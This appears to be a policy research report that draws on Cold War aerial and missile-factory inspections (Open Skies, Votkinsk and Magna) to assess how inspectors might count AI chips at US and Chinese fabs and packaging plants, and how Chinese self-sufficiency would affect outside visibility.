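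Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The plan, soon called Open Skies, would not have limited any weapon. Eisenhower hoped it would reduce the fear of surprise attack and lead to an inspection system good enough to support reductions later. He admitted that no known method could make certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

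American officials presented the details in late August (Boulden 1990, *Open Skies*). The blueprints would give the strength, equipment and location of all major forces and list every military plant. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information at the same time, in stages, and observers could spot-check it immediately. Each country would fly its own planes, with a representative of the host country aboard. As in a mutual count of chips, each side would declare what it had and could check the other's declaration.

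### Equal rights and unequal gains

A country gains from such an exchange only what it didn't already know. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States knew the locations of 30% of Soviet military sites, the Soviet Union knew 90% of American ones, and the flights would reveal the rest. With identical rights, Washington would learn the locations of 70% of its rival's sites, while Moscow would learn only 10%.

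At breakfast with the British on July 20, Eisenhower said the United States would lose nothing by allowing mutual overflights, because the Russians already knew where American installations were. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955) records his example, an official report on the atomic bomb that included a map of the Hanford plutonium works. In a cable to Washington drafted the same day, the *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported that military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviets.

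Supporters of the plan soon conceded in public that it "would not be an equal bargain," as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) put it. Anyone could hire a private plane and photograph 99% of American territory. American pilots could not fly far past the Soviet border without being shot at, and camera balloons drifted with the wind. The magazine suggested that Moscow also had a political reason to refuse, because the photographs would have shown its forced-labor camps.

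### The Soviet plan and Khrushchev's answer

The Soviet government had proposed its own inspection system on May 10. Observers at ground "control posts" at ports, railway junctions and airfields and on main roads would watch for troops gathering for an attack. The posts were part of a package that included a staged ban on nuclear weapons and a ceiling of 1 million to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Western governments had proposed that ceiling themselves. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented the package again at Geneva just before Eisenhower spoke, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*.

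Each plan was best at detecting the kind of attack its author feared. Control posts would have revealed an army massing near a border, as Germany's had in 1941. Bombers could have struck before any army moved, but aerial photographs would have shown their bases. Each plan also suited its author's need for secrecy. Inspectors at a railway junction, for example, would have learned little about a missile plant hundreds of miles away.

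Bulganin responded politely to Eisenhower's offer, but at a buffet that evening Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that the flights would only help both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He also objected that the plan left armaments at their existing level and might even allow an increase. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Eisenhower's memoirs, which Boulden quotes, put Khrushchev's objection more bluntly, as a charge that the idea was a "bald espionage plot."

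Khrushchev had good reason to worry about espionage. The historian Marc Trachtenberg explains in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that American defense policy assumed the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons in a war. Such a strike would have to destroy enough Soviet forces to prevent massive retaliation, so photographs of Soviet bases would have helped the officers planning it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the access that would have reassured Washington would also have made the Soviet Union less secure.

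The Soviets may also have worried about the effects of inspection at home. In April 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, observed that they seemed more ready for inspection but unsure what it might do to their political system (*Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington*, 1957).

### Was the offer sincere?

The proposal came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, an aide to Eisenhower, had assembled in June at the Quantico marine base. Boulden reports that the panel expected the American military lead to shrink over the next five years. It wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow refused, the United States could justify a large increase in military spending.

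Some officials doubted the panel's whole approach. Lieutenant Colonel Corso, who reviewed its *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955), rejected the idea that arms control could rest on trust, because he thought no Communist government could be trusted. Dulles, who was interested in the publicity, wrote in a cable that the offer might deprive Moscow of the propaganda advantage of its "ban the bomb" slogan. He also warned that nobody in Washington should hint that the apparently spontaneous move had been planned.

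Trachtenberg concludes that American officials more or less took a Soviet refusal for granted, and that Dulles in particular treated arms control as public relations. He cites General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force and said he could launch a surprise attack on Russia no matter how many planes were flying overhead. If LeMay was right, the plan would have done little to guard against surprise attack, which was its stated purpose.

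Private records also contain evidence that Eisenhower meant the proposal seriously. A week after Geneva, he told the National Security Council that he had offered Khrushchev a trade in which the United States would accept the Soviet control posts if Moscow accepted the flights. Dulles urged the council not to treat the follow-up as a propaganda stunt. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), which records both remarks, was top secret, so neither man was trying to impress the public. Trachtenberg considers Charles Appleby's 1987 dissertation the best study of the subject, though it takes Eisenhower's policy much more seriously than he does.

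Accounts differ on what Khrushchev thought of the plan. Bohlen wrote that Khrushchev considered Eisenhower sincere, while Eisenhower told the council that Khrushchev had called the plan mainly a propaganda move. Khrushchev may have said both.

Eisenhower probably would have honored Open Skies, though he had little reason to expect Moscow to accept it. Honoring it would have been easy because he believed he was giving up almost nothing, so the Soviets could infer little from his sincerity about whether the terms were fair.

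### How the price of access rose

Soviet objections changed over the following year. In early August 1955 Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that they could hide anything from aerial cameras. He also complained that the plan left out forces stationed abroad, where the United States had many bases. The Americans extended the offer to overseas bases later that month. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said his government could consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of disarmament. Both governments had admitted that they could not enforce the ban on nuclear weapons planned for that stage.

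Boulden reports that the United Nations General Assembly endorsed work on Open Skies in December by 56 votes to 7. But Britain and France, whose voters wanted actual reductions, did not like a plan that put inspection first. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argues that Washington had also weakened its position by praising the plan so highly. Moscow could see how much the Americans wanted aerial access and demanded the 1.5 million troop ceiling in return. To meet that ceiling, the United States would have had to abandon or thin out its overseas bases.

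In 1956 the Americans reduced their proposal to a trial zone of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles in each country, without any sensitive installations. Moscow refused that too, but the next year it offered to open about 2.8 million square miles of its own territory in exchange for a similar area of the United States. The Soviet zone was in eastern Siberia, far from most of the country's people and industry. Exchanging similar areas would again have given one side more information than the other, this time in Moscow's favor. The talks broke down later in 1957 without an agreement.

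### Looking without permission

By then the United States was already taking photographs without Soviet consent. Eisenhower had approved development of the U-2 high-altitude spy plane in November 1954, eight months before he spoke at Geneva. It first flew over the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956. The president alone decided whether to allow overflights, according to the State Department's *Organization of U.S. Intelligence*. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start, but fighters couldn't climb high enough to reach them. Moscow protested to Washington but didn't tell the Soviet public about the flights. Doing so would have revealed that Soviet defenses couldn't stop them. The U-2 flew about two dozen missions over the country before a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960.

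The early U-2 flights helped correct the "bomber gap," the belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, just before the Geneva summit, Soviet pilots had apparently flown the same few new Bison bombers past foreign observers more than once. American estimates in the mid-1950s projected 600 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. In July 1956 the U-2 photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any. The Soviet heavy bomber force never reached 200 aircraft in those years.

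The belief in a "missile gap" took longer to correct. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, some American estimates allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The U-2 had covered too little territory to rule out hidden launch sites. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union in one mission than all the U-2 flights had together. By September 1961 the official American estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers.

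Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that reconnaissance satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. Moscow had its own satellites from 1962, and a decade later the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's. Washington thus got much of the photography it had asked for in 1955, but it never got the blueprints, which would have listed equipment and military plants.

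### Whether secrecy protected the Soviet Union

Secrecy hurt Moscow. Because Americans couldn't see how few bombers the Soviet Union had, they prepared for many more. Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force budget in 1956, mostly for bombers. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If Khrushchev had accepted Open Skies, American hawks would have lost one of their best arguments.

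Bad estimates were only part of the reason for the buildup. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still expanded its missile program. The armed services wanted the weapons, and some officials valued superiority for its own sake.

Events after the exposure also support Khrushchev's side of the argument. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a White House aide named Carl Kaysen worked out how the United States might destroy most Soviet nuclear forces in a small first strike. The plan looked possible on paper because those forces had turned out to be few and vulnerable. Kennedy didn't adopt it, but a Soviet general would have feared exactly this use of intelligence. In October a senior Pentagon official publicly described America's large nuclear lead. A year later Khrushchev placed missiles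 in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness that Washington had exposed.

Secrecy therefore protected the Soviet Union for a few years and gave the United States a reason to build more weapons. Which effect mattered more depends on how likely an American first strike was in the late 1950s, which historians can't measure.

### The 1992 treaty

In a May 1989 speech at Texas A&M University, President George H. W. Bush revived the idea and called for a broader and more intrusive plan than Eisenhower's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. It let members fly unarmed reconnaissance planes over one another's territory. Jones (2014), in *Open Skies*, counts more than 30 members besides the United States and Russia.

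Eisenhower's plan would have allowed almost unlimited flights, whereas the treaty limited them. Each country had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make, which could not exceed the passive quota. The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany and France had 12 each, and Portugal had two. The quotas limited how much information an inspected country might give up in a year, though they could not make the flights equally informative.

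The treaty also kept richer countries from using better equipment by requiring every sensor to be of a type that all members could buy. Cameras could resolve objects no smaller than 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study a weapon's details. Radar images were ten times coarser. The host country could inspect the equipment, put its own people on board, and insist that the visitors use its plane. It could not close an area to keep it secret, but it had about three days' notice before the visitors arrived, enough time to move some equipment indoors.

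The observing country had to share its pictures with the country it had photographed, and any other member could buy copies. This access was the treaty's greatest benefit for governments without spy satellites. It also gave all members the same evidence to use in disputes, whereas a country may keep its satellite photographs secret to avoid revealing how sharp they are.

The United States and Russia gained less, because both had satellites. A dissertation by Gabriele (1998) examined the treaty's value to a country with its own spy satellites, including whether the flights could supplement the satellites or build confidence. The Fulcrum describes the same debate today, with some analysts thinking commercial imagery has made the flights unnecessary and others valuing the act of letting a rival look.

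The arrangement failed over disputes about access. Russia limited flights over its heavily armed Kaliningrad region to 500 kilometers and kept planes away from the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2019 it refused to allow a flight over a large military exercise. The United States, the more open country, also made Khrushchev's complaint, accusing Russia of using its flights to map American infrastructure for possible attack. Critics of withdrawal, such as Responsible Statecraft (2020), wanted the United States to keep working on these problems with its allies, but it left on November 22, 2020.

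Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get satisfactory guarantees and left in December 2021. Image sharing had made the treaty attractive to small countries, but after the United States withdrew, Moscow feared that sharing would also let Washington keep watching Russia without being watched in return.

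### How far the comparison holds for chips

A chip exchange with identical rights would have much the same flaw as Eisenhower's offer. If each government opened its sales and production records, Washington would learn a great deal about Huawei, while Beijing would receive many numbers it could already estimate from Nvidia's accounts. Marquardt, who studies transparency in American foreign policy, argues that Washington has used calls for military openness to discipline its rivals, and some Chinese scholars make a similar argument. Bulganin's complaint about bases abroad also has a counterpart, since an exchange that covered only American territory would leave out TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

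The comparison is weakest on photography. A Bison was about 50 meters long and stood on an airfield, so an analyst could count every bomber at a base from one clear picture. A photograph of SMIC's roof can't show how many dies work. When Khrushchev refused, the United States could wait for a better camera, but apart from spying, it has no substitute for a Chinese fab's production records. A Chinese refusal would therefore hurt the United States more than the Soviet refusal did, which gives Beijing more bargaining power.

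In 1955, the Soviet Union had fewer bombers and warheads than the United States, but Americans could not be sure of that, and many feared they were falling behind. Today, Huawei is clearly behind Nvidia, and would be even if it made three times as many chips as estimated. A better count of Chinese chips would therefore be useful mainly for checking whether China had kept chips out of a declaration.

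Beijing would also have more to gain from reciprocal access than Moscow did. Eisenhower offered the Soviets a view of bases whose locations he believed they already knew. Reciprocal access could let Chinese officials confirm the American chip total, which they cannot do now.

Governments might still refuse to open their own plants. Eisenhower had asked for everything "from one end of our countries to the other," but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. Some early treaties relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles, including at a factory, before long-range ones. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand when ready.

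## Monitoring foundries and packaging plants on both sides

A limited system like the one Baker recommends could begin at the plants that make AI chips, where inspectors could count each chip before it ships. Foreign inspectors have not yet counted a chip plant's output under any treaty, but nuclear inspectors and the chip industry's own quality engineers already do much of the work this would require.

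### From wafer to finished chip

Each side would first declare every plant that makes logic dies, HBM or finished packages. The declaration would give the serial number of each lithography scanner, bonding machine and tester. It would also include floor plans and an opening inventory of unfinished wafers, stored dies, memory stacks and finished chips.

Inspectors would then walk through each building and check it against its floor plan. Nuclear inspectors call this design information verification and use it to look for hidden rooms and equipment. Chip inspectors would have to come back after any construction work, because the owner could have added a production line.

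Wafers are fairly easy to count. In a modern fab, they travel in sealed boxes of up to 25. Each wafer has its own laser-marked number, and software logs every machine it passes through. The fab's owner controls that software, so inspectors would need a second source of data. Baker describes instruments on the machines, or on their power supplies, that would record production levels. Inspectors could also check the plant's purchases of manufacturing materials.

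At the end of the production line, the fab tests every die. Inspectors would record how many pass, but they would also have to track the failures. Otherwise the owner could write off good dies as scrap and package them somewhere else. Under Baker's scheme, inspectors watch unwanted chips being destroyed, and they could do the same for rejected dies.

At the packaging plant, inspectors would count logic dies and memory stacks as they arrived and record a serial number for each finished package. Portal monitoring, a permanent watch on the exits, would confirm that nothing else left. The inspectors could then check whether the numbers agree:

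Unaccounted dies = opening stock + good dies made − dies packaged − dies destroyed − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. It rarely comes to exactly zero, because some material sticks to pipes and filters. Dies are separate objects, so a shortfall would be harder to explain away. Chip inspectors would need to follow individual batches, since an Ascend chip may take eight months to go from new wafer to finished package.

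Suppose a plant starts 2,000 wafers of 910C dies in a month, and 20% of dies and 75% of packages work:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 2,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 160,000 |
| Dies that pass testing | 32,000 |
| Memory stacks needed | 128,000 |
| Packages assembled | 16,000 |
| Packages that work | 12,000 |

To hide a tenth of its output, or 1,200 chips, the owner would have to divert 3,200 good dies. If inspectors counted only wafers, the owner could conceal the diversion by reporting a die yield of 18% instead of 20%, and no outsider could challenge such a small difference. If inspectors also counted good and rejected dies, they would find 3,200 missing. The owner would also need 12,800 unrecorded memory stacks.

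### Why packaging may be the best place to count

If inspectors could watch only one step, packaging would probably be the best choice. Only the dies that worked reach packaging, so the fab's yield no longer affects the count. Inspectors would also have fewer objects to count, since 160,000 dies become 16,000 packages in the example.

Packaging also brings together two supply chains, logic and memory. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so a false count of either part would not match the count of the other. This check works best when different companies make the two parts, as SK Hynix and TSMC do for Nvidia. It is weaker in China, where the government could tell SMIC and CXMT to falsify their records so that they match.

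An AI chip is easier to recognize once it is packaged. A wafer of Ascend dies looks much like a wafer of phone processors to anyone who can't examine the circuits, but a large logic die surrounded by HBM is distinctive. Packaging plants already use X-rays to look for bad joints. A lower-resolution X-ray could show how many dies and memory stacks a package holds without revealing the design.

Serial numbers recorded at the packaging plant would also help inspectors when they later visit data centers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that inspectors at a data center can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. It cites the Supermicro indictment as an example of how people can fake an on-site inspection. A list that inspectors made at the packaging plant would be harder to fake than one the data center's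 owner supplied.

The main weakness of monitoring packaging is that an undeclared packaging line is easier to build than an undeclared fab. It doesn't need the most advanced lithography scanners, and China already has experienced packaging companies. If one packaging wafer holds about 20 chips of the 910C's size, a hidden line making 100,000 chips a year would need to process only about 400 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's packaging capacity. Inspectors would therefore still have to count dies as they left the fab, so that none could be diverted to a hidden packaging line.

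### How chips could escape the count

Baker describes three ways a state could secretly produce AI chips and lists checks for each. He presents them to show that such a system is possible, not as a policy recommendation. The last column applies them to the plants described in earlier sections:

| Path | Baker's checks | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Declared machines make more than the owner reports | Instruments on machines; records of material purchases; portal monitoring | Good dies leave as scrap |
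| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Searches for machines; layout checks; purchase records; portal monitoring | Wafers move through connected buildings that officially make older chips |
| The state builds undeclared fabs | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; challenge inspections | Chinese toolmakers' sales are hard for outsiders to see |

In a challenge inspection, one side names a suspicious site and the other has to admit inspectors at short notice, so somebody has to suspect the site first. Baker looked at the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth, inspectors had unusual powers after the Gulf War. Before that war, the agency had concentrated on declared sites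 and missed Iraq's secret program. A chip agreement that covered only declared plants would have the same weakness.

Unpackaged dies are easy to hide. Huawei reportedly obtained at least two million from TSMC, and two million dies of the 910C's size contain only about one cubic meter of silicon. Satellites couldn't find them in a warehouse. But the dies can't run a model until they are packaged, so inspectors at a packaging plant would catch undeclared dies if the owner tried to package them there. A state that left the treaty could package its whole stockpile openly.

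An owner could also label AI chips as something else, such as network processors. Inspectors could check for this by examining packages at random. If 1% of the packages labeled as network processors were really AI chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The sample would have to cover every product made on lines that could assemble AI chips, including products the owner said were outside the scope of the inspection.

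### How easy the supply chain is to monitor

Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible, and think the methods would take less than a year to develop. They give the same rating to using intelligence agencies to find unregistered plants, because building a secret chip supply chain looks very difficult. They rate tracking raw materials and components as moderately feasible and estimate one to three years of development, partly because many of the materials have other uses.

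These ratings describe how hard the methods would be to develop if governments badly wanted an agreement. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews among the methods but leave the details of tracking production to future work.

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the treaty's technical body monitor logic and memory fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another treaty member, would require the consent of every government on the treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China.

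The notes to the article call the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate." The same wording appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty adds a caveat, missing from the website, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Huawei's chips avoid most of the bottlenecks on which the claim depends:

| Step | Bottleneck in the notes | Huawei's supply |
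|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines | Older scanners that many Chinese fabs also use |
| Logic dies | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | SMIC, plus fabs that Huawei is equipping |
| Memory | Two or three HBM makers | CXMT, XMC and a foreign stockpile; the 950PR probably uses no HBM |

The notes also say that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialized arithmetic circuits. Checking for a large amount of HBM would probably miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and checking for the specialized circuits would require someone to examine them. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

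Relatively few Chinese plants can make a competitive AI chip. SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 advanced wafers a month is small compared with China's total output of older chips. Inspectors with full access could probably watch the main logic, memory and packaging sites, and visit less advanced fabs occasionally. Chemical weapons inspectors similarly adjust the length and intensity of a visit to the risk, according to Wasil and colleagues.

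Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. For SMIC, that would give only a loose upper limit, because outsiders don't know how heavily it uses those machines. Inspectors would learn much more by counting wafers and dies.

The second half of the claim, that the supply chain is hard to copy in secret, is more doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. The discovery of Huawei's reported secret fabs supports the argument, though their output is still unknown. The argument also covers only frontier chips, and an Ascend chip well behind Nvidia's best would still count toward the total.

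Article VI's fallback is to halt production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. This should work if the owner cuts the power completely, because the plant then can't keep its air clean enough to make chips. A shutdown would be harder to confirm if the fab kept its air systems running so that it could restart quickly. SMIC would want to keep them running, since it also makes phone processors that the treaty would allow.

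### What inspectors did at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors at each other's missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the production of new ones. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant around the clock for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not go inside.

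The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The job was difficult because the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to an official history of the inspections in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. One measurable difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

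The treaty let the Americans weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and scan the missile inside its canister. They could also have a canister opened for inspection eight times a year. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 57% chance of finding at least one. That chance is modest, but the Soviet Union would have risked the whole treaty with each missile it hid.

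The Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, owned by Hercules, a private company. The plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered this plant to give the Soviets an equivalent right. The two rights were formally equal, but only the Americans were watching a plant where cheating was a practical possibility.

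Preparing a private plant for foreign inspectors took months. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, thanked Hercules for cooperating after a difficult start. He promised that American escorts would make sure the visitors did "what they have to, but no more."

The work was mostly routine. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week, and the inspectors observed every one that left. They measured large cargo with a tape and a fixed rod and walked the two-mile fence at random times. The American team in Votkinsk included 23 employees of the contractor Hughes Technical Services, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. The Air Force made ten cargo flights in January 1989 to deliver furniture and equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

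Technology caused the most trouble. The Americans had relied on a large imaging machine called CargoScan to prove that no SS-20s were leaving, but it was still not working after a year, and the United States did not consider the inspection system fully operational until it was. In March 1990, after the scanner was installed, Soviet officials moved several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The United States protested, and the two governments agreed on procedures for using the machine.

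They could also take such arguments to a joint commission, which began meeting in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on problems at the two factories. The sides revised small details as they went. In December 1989, for example, they cut from 3.68 meters to 3.25 the length at which the Soviets could treat cargo at Magna as a possible missile stage. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how their colleagues in Utah were being treated, so the American commanders sometimes flew to Magna to see for themselves.

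The inspections lasted, which is probably the most encouraging result. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk after their inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, because the START treaty on long-range missiles also provided for monitoring there, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They left when START expired in December 2009. Its successor did not restore the monitoring, partly because Moscow considered it one-sided, since Russia was still building new long-range missiles and the United States was not.

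Russia later broke the INF Treaty with a cruise missile from a different manufacturer, so inspectors at the Votkinsk plant's gate would have learned nothing about it even if they had still been there. According to Baker, the United States publicly accused Russia about five years after the missile's development began.

Chips are much harder to monitor at a factory gate than missiles. The inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a rocket stage, but 10,000 AI chips in standard trays would fit on a pallet or two. Nvidia is estimated to produce about 16,000 chips a day in 2026, and Huawei about 4,000. Inspectors would need automatic scanners from the first day, but CargoScan's history suggests they might arrive late. The scanners would mainly have to catch bulk shipments, because a few chips in an employee's pocket would not matter to a national count.

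### When the plants are in other countries

The United States could open the Magna missile plant to Soviet inspectors because it was in Utah. Most American-designed AI chips still come from Taiwan, with memory from South Korea and some packaging and testing elsewhere in Asia, although companies are building plants in the United States. An American promise of access would therefore depend on governments and companies that had not signed the agreement.

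China's position is simpler because nearly all the plants Washington would want to inspect are in China, and Beijing can open them to inspectors. Washington could also ask the Dutch and Japanese governments for records of the machines their companies sold to SMIC. Beijing would have to ask America's allies for access, and it has no formal way of asking Taiwan.

The INF Treaty also involved inspections in third countries. The American missiles were based in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and all five governments agreed to admit Soviet inspectors. The U.S. Code records inspections in Germany and the Czech Republic, as well as American escorts for teams visiting the countries that hosted the missiles. This precedent fits TSMC less well. The missiles belonged to one of the two superpowers, and Moscow had diplomatic relations with every country involved, whereas TSMC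 belongs to its shareholders and operates in Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

Sending Chinese officials to TSMC would probably be unacceptable to both Taiwan and Beijing. Taiwan's government would fear that the visits implied Chinese authority over the island. Beijing would need permission from a government it says has no right to exist as a separate state. Taiwan's national security law also punishes people who pass listed key technologies, including advanced chipmaking, to China. Taiwan would have to change the law or grant an exemption before a TSMC engineer could explain a production line to a Chinese inspector without risking prosecution.

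The nuclear inspections that Taiwan already accepts offer a way around some of this. The IAEA continued them after it recognized Beijing as China's representative in December 1971, and it describes its dealings with Taiwan's authorities as nongovernmental. A chip agency could deal with Taiwan on the same terms and send inspectors from countries acceptable to both governments. Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for half a century, but it did not depend on those inspectors to measure a rival's strength, as it would here.

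The two governments could also avoid monitoring plants in Taiwan by counting chips when they arrive in the United States. That would miss every American-designed chip that went elsewhere. Many chips also reach the United States inside servers from Mexico, so inspectors would have to open the servers or trust their labels. A border count might be enough for a treaty that limited only the chips in each country, but it couldn't show how many Nvidia chips existed worldwide.

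South Korea would be easier diplomatically, since it has normal relations with both governments. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory plants in China, which gives Beijing some influence over them. Both companies would still hesitate to show Chinese inspectors their HBM production, because CXMT is trying to catch up with them. Counting sealed boxes of memory as they left the plant would reveal much less.

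Identical access could reveal more to one side than the other. An American inspector inside SMIC would see manufacturing methods that TSMC has already surpassed, though the yields might help Washington aim its sanctions. A Chinese inspector inside TSMC might see methods that SMIC has spent years trying to develop. Sabotage would also cost TSMC more. In early 2019 one bad batch of chemicals cut its quarterly revenue by about $550 million, so the company would have reason to keep any outsider away from its machines. Monitoring the gates, as at Votkinsk, would reduce both risks, but inspectors would have to rely on the company's own count of rejected dies.

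Under Article VI, any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If Beijing rejected every arrangement for inspecting TSMC because of Taiwan's status, it could argue that the treaty required TSMC to stop. A shutdown would halt most production of American-designed AI chips while SMIC, which inspectors could monitor, kept working. American negotiators would presumably insist on settling the arrangement for Taiwan before they accepted the rule.

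## How Chinese self-sufficiency and American onshoring would change visibility

Governments could take years to agree on inspections, and the Chinese and American supply chains are changing in the meantime. China is trying to make more of its own chipmaking tools and memory, while the United States is moving chip production onshore.

Much of what outsiders know about Huawei's output comes from its foreign suppliers. Analysts could estimate its memory stockpile, for example, because Samsung had sold most of it. When a Chinese supplier replaces a foreign one, outsiders lose that kind of evidence unless the new supplier publishes equally useful information.

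### Lithography and other tools

China depends most on foreign companies for lithography. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the world lithography market at 0.2% in 2025. Their share was 9.8% for deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer, and 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools.

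Chinese toolmakers have a much larger share at home. Their machines made up about 35% of the tools installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The toolmakers received only about 23% of what Chinese companies spent on new tools that year, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). The flash memory maker YMTC is aiming for 70% domestic tools but still needs foreign ones for its advanced products, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

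The first Chinese immersion scanners come from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations, so reporters had to identify its owners and address from corporate and recruitment records. ASML, by contrast, publishes the share of its revenue that comes from China, which was about 16% in the first half of 2026. To count Aishengna's scanners, an analyst would need a source inside the company or its customers.

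Foreign parts could provide another clue, but it may not last either. SMEE, an older Chinese maker of wafer-printing machines, says it buys more than 90% of their key components in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

Chinese scanners probably won't be able to replace ASML's in advanced production for years. The AI Futures Project judged that China's best immersion prototype in 2025 was comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed another eight years to build a scanner capable of 7-nanometer production, and TSMC started such production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach this point between 2033 and 2036. A second method, which compares the two industries from their beginnings, gives 2032 to 2038.

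These dates are based on the history of one company, ASML, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked, and Chinese companies can take ASML's machines apart and hire its former employees. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have fully domestic immersion scanners by 2030. If foreign sales to China ended after such machines were ready, China would lose less production, but outsiders would still lose the sales records.

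Naura and AMEC, two of the largest Chinese toolmakers, are listed companies that publish accounts, so their reported sales could partly replace the foreign records for etching and deposition. But analysts would have many more companies to follow. Dozens of Chinese firms now make tools for every step of production, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*.

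### Servicing and photoresist

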